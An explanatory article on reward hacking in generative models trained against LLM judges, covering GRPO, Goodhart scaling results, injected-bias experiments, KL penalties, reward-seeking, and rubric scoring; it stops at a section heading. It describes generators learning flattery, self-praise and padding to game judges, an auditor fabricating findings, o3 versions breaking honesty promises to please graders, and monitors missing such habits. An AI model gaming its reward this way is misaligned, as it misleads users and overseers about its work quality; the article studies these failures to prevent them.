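# How generative models exploit the judges that train them, and whether decomposed judgments reduce it

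## How a judge's score trains a generator, and what reward hacking is

Reward hacking happens when a model trained to raise a score does so without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. It matters for models that generate text and images because much of their training now depends on scores from another model. A developer first trains such a *generator* on a large body of existing text or images and then fine-tunes it. During fine-tuning, the generator produces new outputs, a second model called the *judge* scores them, and a training program adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use judges for qualities that no simple rule can check, such as whether medical advice is clear or a story is worth reading, because people are too slow and too expensive to score every output of a training run.

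The judge's score is a *proxy reward*, a number that stands in for the quality people want. Under Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. During training, a generator may learn to write longer answers, phrase them confidently or praise them, because doing so can raise the score as much as improving the answers would.

One proposed remedy for reward hacking is to break up the judgment. The developer asks the judge for separate verdicts on criteria, steps or factual claims instead of a single overall score, or has it reason in writing before it gives a score. Such judges seem harder to exploit, but whether they are depends on how their scores are used to train the generator and how their mistakes affect that training.

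### The training loop

Most recent experiments on reward hacking use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics. ("Policy" is the field's word for the generator.) For each prompt, the generator writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word at random from a set of probabilities. The judge scores every answer. The program then compares the scores within the group and changes the generator's parameters slightly, making the better-scoring answers more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so. It repeats this with new prompts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question; later experiments often use 8 or 16.

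The comparison within the group yields a number for each answer, its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prompt asks for a short explanation of the tides, and the judge marks four answers from 0 to 1. The four marks below have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.255.

| Answer | Judge's mark | Mark minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
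| A | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |

The update pushes the generator towards A, away from D and slightly away from C, and B has no effect. (Implementations compute the standard deviation differently and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, so the exact figures vary.) Every word of A receives the same advantage, so if A scored 0.9 because of a sound explanation and a flattering last line, the update reinforces both.

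Dividing by the standard deviation can produce large advantages even when the judge gives the answers almost the same mark. Marks of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, nearly as large as those in the table. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts on which almost all answers succeed or almost all fail. With pass-or-fail marks, a single pass among four answers gets an advantage of 1.73, while each of three passes gets 0.58. A judge's mistake therefore has the most effect when it passes one bad answer in a group of failures. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw generators exploit their judges only on hard prompts, where such groups are common.

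Many training runs also penalize the generator for moving away from its starting point. This KL penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute the divergence, one samples outputs from the current generator, divides each output's current probability by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero when the two models are identical and grows as their output probabilities diverge. Training then raises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04.

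*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, gives a formula for the penalty's effect on the final model. If two pictures were equally probable at the start, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is exp(difference in proxy reward / β). With a difference of 0.2, the higher-scoring picture ends up about 7 times as probable when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as probable when β is 0.02. The formula doesn't include real quality, so the penalty holds back deserved and undeserved gains equally. He and colleagues object to this because the starting model is usually worse than what training could reach. The training loop is the same for pictures as for text, except that an image generator works by removing noise in many steps and the judge scores only the finished picture.

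### Kinds of judge

The oldest kind of judge in this field is the *preference reward model*, a language model with an extra output that gives a number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would choose. Another kind is a *prompted language model*, which receives the user's request, the answer and marking instructions, and returns a mark. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used marks from 0 to 9. Both kinds of judge are usually *holistic*, meaning they give one verdict on the whole output.

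A *rubric judge* decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a weighted list written for that prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, with credit also for avoiding listed faults. A *reasoning judge* writes out an analysis before giving a score, with or without a rubric.

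### What counts as hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It applies to a pair of reward functions, the proxy and the true one, and a set of policies the system might adopt. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that π′ has a higher expected reward than π under the proxy but a lower one under the true function.

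Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore harmless in some cases but not in others, and it is not obvious by inspection which cases are harmless.

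The harmless cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic on half of all days and nothing on the others, while another cleans only the kitchen. The first earns 0.5 from the supposedly safe proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. The second earns 0 and is worth 1, so the first gets the higher score even though the second is worth more to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all random policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Text generators are random policies, so for practical purposes any imperfect judge is hackable.

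Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since a given training run may never come near the policies that would cause problems. They conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimization.

Later definitions are based on the results of training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures hacking against a base policy, such as the model before fine-tuning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this is less strict than the 2022 definition, and He and colleagues adopt a version of it for images. The 2024 definition misses cases where a generator improves greatly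 and then loses half of the improvement while its scores keep rising, because the generator is still better than when it started.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, catch that case by looking at direction. They write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true reward + bias + noise

The bias term depends on features of the output that raise the judge's score for no good reason. Hacking, in this sense, is the period of training in which the average bias term grows while the average true reward stalls or falls. Researchers who experiment with language-model judges mostly use the word this way, whether or not they state the definition, because hacking then shows up on a graph as two diverging curves.

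Noise alone does not produce that picture. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the simplest case, in which the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. Among outputs whose proxy score lies some distance above average, expected true quality lies above average by that distance times

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

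If noise varies as much as quality does, half of any apparent gain is real, and if it varies a quarter as much, four fifths is. This share is always positive, so selecting harder on the judge's score always brings some true improvement, though less than the rise in score. True quality can fall while the score rises only if the judge's errors depend on the output in a way that training can reinforce, or if the noise has a distribution outside these assumptions, such as one with rare, enormous errors.

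### The rise and fall of the gold score

Before 2022, researchers had seen generators get worse under continued training, but measuring the effect with human graders cost too much. Gao and colleagues replaced the graders with a preference reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and they trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a generator against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the same outputs.

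Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the generator stays unchanged and writes n answers, and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the generator changes. They used PPO, the predecessor of GRPO. PPO estimates its baseline with a separate model instead of a group average. They measured the amount of optimization in both cases by the KL divergence from the starting generator. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

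With d for the square root of that divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, two simple curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL penalty's coefficient. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the peak's height and its distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, so it describes more than the data used to choose it.

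They interpret the two constants as two kinds of error. The gap between α and the slope of the proxy score reflects ordinary noise, which wastes optimization effort. β reflects the proxy's failures on outputs unlike its training data. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the training pairs, the proxy rewards length, and the generator eventually writes answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better.

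For example, the generator was asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, and the gold model gave it −0.34. Results for individual questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

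β fell steadily as the proxy grew, and in reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so a larger proxy mainly made the gold score peak later and higher. More training data for the proxy also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons did. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about as wide.

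The KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier but did not raise it at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues compare this effect to stopping the training early, and they warn that the result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement. The same KL distance can therefore correspond to different amounts of exploitation under the two methods.

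Four years later Liu and colleagues repeated the design with language models as judges. They used gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter model, as the gold judge and trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its marks. Generators trained against judges that mark without reasoning mostly reached those judges' top mark of 9, while their marks from the gold judge rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold marks again peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, but none prevented the fall. Gold scores also stopped rising in experiments with rubric judges. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the gold score fell while the training judge's score climbed, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the gold score levelled off under a weak judge.

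### Checking against a second judge

The training graph alone cannot show reward hacking, because the proxy reward also rises in runs without hacking. Detecting it requires a separate judge that is not used in training. The cheapest method, which follows Gao and colleagues, is to have a stronger "gold" judge periodically score the same outputs as the training judge, then compare the two curves. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 steps, using test prompts from outside the training data. Their gold judge cost about twenty times as much to run as the training judge, which is why developers do not train against the better judge.

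Using a panel of judges dilutes the quirks of any single gold judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used three leading models from different companies and counted a credit as false only when all three rejected it. They call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth. When they checked its members against human graders in medicine and science, the models agreed with the humans about as well as human graders agree with one another. Human comparison remains the standard underlying all the others, but its cost mostly limits it to spot checks like these.

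Another way to detect reward hacking is to check a different quality, rather than have a different judge check the same one. He and colleagues trained an image generator on how well software could read the lettering in its pictures, and the generator produced legible signs amid visual noise and blurred backgrounds. These pictures would have passed a second lettering test. Measures of image quality not used in training can reveal such faults, and criteria left out of the training rubric can do the same for text, provided they cover the fault in question.

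All these checks rely on an inference that Yang and colleagues spell out. Gold judges are biased too, but a constant bias doesn't affect changes in their average score. If a gold judge scores every output too low by the same amount b, its average is true quality minus b. When we subtract one average from a later one, b cancels, so the change in the average equals the change in true quality. The evidence of hacking is therefore that the gold curve starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising, and the size of the gap between them proves little.

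The argument covers only a bias that is the same for all outputs. A gold judge that marks down bullet points applies a constant rule, but if training makes the generator use more of them, the gold curve will fall even though the answers are no worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the generator. They looked for support in the kinds of criteria that the training judge wrongly credited and in the increasingly uniform style of the outputs. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the generator finds something that raises both judges' scores, as some generators did in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, both curves rise and the graph appears to show improvement. Even the 2022 gold model made errors of this kind. On the riddle about holes and water, the answer that the proxy chose from 30,000 described a pothole that lets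 water in and damages passing vehicles, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge.

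## How a judge's biases become the generator's habits

A judge that scores flattering answers slightly too high does little harm when it scores one answer. In training, the same error affects many thousands of comparisons, always in the same direction, and the generator learns to flatter. Random errors don't have this effect. The difference follows from Wang and colleagues' definition of hacking, which treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise.

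Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that contains self-praise, such as a closing remark about how complete the answer is. The generator writes four answers to one prompt, and only the two worst contain such a remark.

| Answer | True quality | Bonus | Noise | Score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.74 | +1.26 | −1.09 |
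| B | 0.70 | 0 | +0.06 | 0.76 | +0.63 | −0.90 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.94 | −0.63 | +0.90 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.06 | 0.96 | −1.26 | +1.09 |

The scores reverse the true order of the answers. The bonus lifts C and D above A and B, and the noise swaps the answers within each pair. The update therefore pushes the generator hardest towards D, the worst answer, instead of A, the best.

The noise in a judge's scores changes from prompt to prompt, so its effects mostly cancel out over many prompts. The effects of a bonus for self-praise add up because it rewards the same behavior every time. The answers that receive it may have nothing else in common, since one prompt may concern tax law and the next a poem.

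Because GRPO compares answers within a group, the bias affects training only when some answers in the group have the feature and others lack it. If no answer praises itself, the bonus changes nothing, so the generator has to produce self-praise by chance before training can reinforce it. A remark that occurs in 1 percent of answers appears in about 8 percent of groups of eight, compared with fewer than 1 percent for a remark that occurs in 0.1 percent of answers. If every answer praises itself, subtracting the group mean cancels the bonus, and training again rewards quality. The habit remains, though, because any answer that dropped the remark would lose 0.5.

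### An experiment with known biases

In an ordinary training run, nobody can observe true quality directly, and the judge has many biases at once. Wang and colleagues got around both problems by adding a single bias of their own to each run, in a set-up called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). A "clean" judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge looks for one chosen feature. The reward is the clean score plus 0.5 if the feature is present. The program records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see which one training is raising.

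They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The prompts came from VerInstruct, a dataset for instruction following, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. On each dataset they tried four biases:

- lexical, a bonus for certain words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and the closing "feel free" on HealthBench
- tone, a bonus for blessings and reassuring closings
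- self-praise
- format, a bonus for a rigid three-part structure

Six of the eight runs ended in hacking, with the reward still rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step where the average reward exceeded the average clean score by a set margin and the feature appeared in a set share of the top-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of margins (0.08 to 0.12) and shares (15 to 30 percent) and used the most common starting step. The ranges below give the earliest and latest starting steps across the twelve combinations.

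| Dataset | Bias | Onset step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | tone | no hacking | – | – |
| HealthBench | tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
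| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | format | no hacking | – | – |

The benchmark for the VerInstruct runs was IFBench, another test of instruction following. The untrained model scored 31.7, and training on the clean score alone raised this to 33.3. All three hacked models finished below the untrained one. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The self-praise run fell below the starting point, but the tone and lexical runs ended slightly above it. If HealthBench is the measure of true reward, those two runs don't count as hacking under the 2024 definition, which requires a fall below the base policy. Even so, they gained only between a tenth and a third as much as clean training did.

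Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, showed little of this damage. The VerInstruct model with the self-praise habit scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the one trained on clean scores. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare pairs of answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge also favors the hacked style.

The clean judge is also a language model with its own biases, so "clean" means only that it lacks the added bonus. Two of the researchers marked a sample of answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their marks differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

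### How soon a habit starts and how fast it spreads

Wang and colleagues distinguish a bias's *discoverability*, which shows in how early hacking begins, from its *exploitability*, which shows in how fast the reward grows afterwards.

They explain discoverability by how often the feature accompanies good work early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. Successful answers are those with a clean score above 0.5, and the data come from the first 60 steps, before any onset. If 10 percent of successful answers and 17 percent of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.54, close to the measured values for self-praise. Training on quality alone spreads the feature when the ratio is above 1 but works against it when the ratio is below 1, in which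 case the bonus has to overcome that effect.

Within each dataset, hacking began in the three hacked runs in the order their odds ratios predict. With three runs on each of two datasets, this would happen by luck about once in 36 times. Wang and colleagues report that the pattern also holds with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but their figures contradict this when runs are compared across datasets. The lexical run on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format run on VerInstruct but began hacking far earlier, at step 133 against 316 with the 0.3 bonus (odds ratios 0.79 and 0.88) and step 70 against 262 with the 1.0 bonus (0.87 and 0.95). The datasets differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't refute the pattern within a dataset, but they suggest that something besides the odds ratio affects the timing. One plausible factor is how common the feature is at the start. Wang and colleagues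 suggest rarity as the reason two runs showed no hacking.

A judge's bias seems easier to exploit when the generator can easily produce the feature the judge favors. In five of the six hacked runs, all except format, the habit spread rapidly within 100 steps of onset. When the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in 100 percent of attempts for lexical, 99 for tone, 95 for self-praise and 66 for format.

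Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 brought the onset of the HealthBench lexical run forward from step 133 to step 70, but the format habit took about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 percent of answers at every bonus size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes to this similarity in growth. Where the bonus is the main difference between answers, a larger bonus also increases the standard deviation, so the advantages hardly change. Once the generator has found a judge's bias, a small bias can therefore produce a habit almost as quickly as a large one.

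### Dating the onset from training logs

Real training runs have no clean score, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent could date the onset from the logs a developer would normally have, which contain the step, prompt, rubric, answer and total score. Their detector compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts the suspected feature at various steps and narrows down when it began to spread.

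Over the six hacked runs, the better version of the detector missed the reference onsets by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the format run, where the habit grew gradually. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs missed by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor read answers and written reasoning from 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time, and raised no alarm in three of the six runs. An answer that closes with "feel free to ask" looks normal by itself, and the habit becomes visible only when answers are compared over time.

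Even when the detector dated a change accurately, it did not always identify the cause. On the HealthBench tone run, its estimate was only seven steps late, but it attributed the change to padding with commentary. All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm in a run without hacking.

### Biases that nobody injected

The best-known natural bias in text judges is a preference for longer answers, which they learn from people's tendency to choose the longer of two. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues examined three training settings and found that longer answers accounted for most of the rise in reward. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the apparent improvement. A generator also picks up this bias very easily, because answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so almost every group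 includes a longer answer for training to reinforce.

Flattery became a public example in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The newsletter article *Reinforcement Learning 101* describes a model that validated wrong answers, mirrored users' positions and opened with praise. OpenAI said the following month that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The new reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before release. Its standard evaluations and a small user trial gave good results, although some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

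Human judges may also be open to exploitation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators but not better at the tasks, and that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training than before. This result is now in doubt because an article on the ICLR Blogposts site, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), raises problems with the experimental set-up and reports a failed replication in the one setting it tested. The original study covered reading questions, with two different reward models, and programming, where the reward depended on whether code passed the two easiest tests for each problem. The programming setting therefore shows the effect of training on weak tests rather than on human approval.

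Recent cases with language-model judges are easier to interpret. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by whether it identified a behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to hack both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better, but the auditor also needed to train on harmless targets to keep false accusations rare.

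Wang and colleagues had to inject self-praise, but it can also arise without a bonus. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the ratings as the reward. Zhong repeated this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order. One model praised its own draft as "complete and well-structured" and awarded it full marks. Others claimed human feelings, professed love for the universe or produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the setup is unusual because the judge changes along with the generator. Still, it suggests that a judge's initial biases aren't enough to predict which habit a run will produce, since chance discoveries early in training can decide it.

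### Why a KL penalty slows exploitation without ending it

The formula that He and colleagues give for the KL penalty's effect on the final model also applies to habits such as self-praise. If self-praise is unrelated to quality, a bonus of 0.5 for it multiplies its odds by exp(0.5/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The table below applies this to a generator that starts out praising itself in one answer per thousand. For comparison, the last column gives the factor by which an answer that is really better by 0.2 gains on a worse one.

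| β | Share of answers with self-praise at the optimum | Relative gain of an answer that is better by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.5 times |
| 0.1 | 13% | 7.4 times |
| 0.04 | 99.6% | 148 times |

A KL penalty strong enough to keep self-praise rare also prevents most of the real improvement. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.04, the value *DeepSeekMath* used, almost every answer ends up including self-praise. Adding a stock remark to every answer increases the KL divergence only slightly, because the rest of the answer can stay the same. If the remark initially had a probability of one in a thousand, always including it adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the divergence. Multiplied by β, that is a penalty of 0.28, which is less than the 0.5 bonus for including the remark.

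These figures describe the end point of training. Before that, the penalty weakens each push towards the habit, so a run that stops early may develop a weaker habit. This fits earlier results from Gao and colleagues, who compared the penalty to early stopping, and from Liu and colleagues, who found that no penalty they tried kept the gold score from falling.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a more extreme failure, which can occur when a judge's errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Very large errors are then rare, but still common enough that the generator can exploit them despite the penalty.

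Suppose that the probability of a score above x is 1/x² for large x, because the judge occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Initially, one output in a million scores above 1,000. If the generator changes so that one in a thousand does, the average score rises by at least about 1, while the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The generator could get the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00001 if one output in a million scored above a million. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes. With an exponential tail, where the probability of a score above x is e^(−x), extreme scores are initially so improbable that the same gain requires a divergence close to 1, however high the threshold.

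Kwa and colleagues proved in general that if scores under the starting model have a heavy tail, some generator achieves an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from that model. When the heavy tail comes from the judge's errors, and true quality has a light tail, such a generator is in the limit no better than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also proved that if errors and true quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without bound. They add that independence does not seem to hold in practice. In the self-praise example, it fails whenever the remark is more common in bad answers than in good ones.

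They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text from an ordinary chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail. For random strings of tokens, it was unclear whether the larger model's scores had a heavy tail. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores, on text so improbable that using it would add too little reward for the divergence it caused. Producing the best string 1 percent of the time would add 0.026 to the average reward at a divergence of 13.35.

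Training won't necessarily find a bad generator just because one exists at low divergence, and Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely. They also point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. A judge that marks from 0 to 9, or a rubric judge that reports a share of the available points, can't make an enormous error. The 0.5 bonus in CHERRL was small and bounded, but six runs still ended in hacking under what Wang and colleagues describe as a KL-regularized objective. When a judge's scores are bounded, the danger comes from modest errors that the generator can trigger in almost every answer.

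### Generators that learn what graders reward

Besides specific habits, such as a stock phrase or a flattering close, a generator might learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They use "grader" for any automated process that scores outputs, including a set of software tests. If the grader stopped rewarding self-praise, a reward-seeker would stop praising itself once it learned of the change, while a generator with a self-praise habit would continue until further training removed the habit.

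As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and gave them opposite beliefs by fine-tuning each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies use whichever style their documents said the grader rewards.

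A model that read about the grader's taste in its prompt might recognize a test and change its behavior, so Højmark and colleagues put the information into training documents instead. In early trials with documents about only one party, models assumed that the others shared its preferences. A model might then adopt the grader's style to please users, so the researchers gave the two parties opposing preferences to rule out that explanation. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

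They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, a model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to complete its task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if its documents said that the grader rewards completing tasks, and 9 percent if they said that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time. The late version's rate before reading any documents was already close to 87 percent, so the documents about task completion did not make it more dishonest, and the large change came from the documents about honesty. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though its strength varied between tasks. The balance between users, leadership and a fictional EU law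 changed comparatively little.

Training a model to cheat on tests also strengthened the tendency. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training. Learning to exploit particular graders may therefore make a generator more responsive to graders in general.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The rise in o3 may therefore depend on something about that model or its training.

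One theory attributes reward-seeking to variety in training. A trick that works in only one kind of task is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in every task. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very improbable at the start. The diversity needed grows in a regular way as the initial probability falls. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test claims about them quantitatively. Most arguments about these pressures have so far been qualitative.

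A rubric judge applies a different list of criteria to every prompt, which makes any one fixed trick less useful. But if variety does favour reward-seeking, this variety could also favour a generator that infers the likely criteria from the prompt and writes to satisfy them. Højmark and colleagues studied coding tasks, and it is not known whether training on rubrics has this effect.

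## Scoring against a list of criteria instead of giving one mark

Supporters of rubrics expect a judge that answers a list of narrow questions to be harder to exploit than one that gives a single mark, partly because mistakes on separate questions should average out. Mistakes average out only if they are largely independent.

### From criteria to a reward

Experts write some rubrics by hand, as physicians did for HealthBench, but training sets contain tens of thousands of prompts, so developers usually have a language model write the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria that a grader could check one at a time. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected answers of varying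 quality from small models and asked a larger model to list all the ways an answer could fail.

The model that writes the criteria usually also rates their importance. Viswanathan and colleagues asked for a weight from 0 to 100. Gunjal and colleagues had the model label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid), and assigned these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. For each criterion k, the judge returns a verdict c, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. With K criteria and weights w, the reward is

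reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so long and short rubrics are comparable.

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting acidosis too quickly is risky. The table applies a slightly shortened version of this question's rubric to two invented answers, including Answer B, which recommends the full 780 mEq.

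| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower dose | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | not met | met |
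| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | not met | not met |
| Mentions the risks of correcting too fast (pitfall) | 0.9 | met | not met |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 | 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32 |

If the judge mistook a vague remark in B, such as "monitor the patient closely", for a mention of the risks, B's reward would rise from 0.32 to 0.49.

A judge can grade all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the cost rises by a much smaller factor. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a hybrid, in which the judge reads the whole list and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. They call this implicit aggregation, and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. The hybrid is closer to a holistic judge with detailed instructions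 than to a set of separate verdicts.

### Why a list might be harder to exploit

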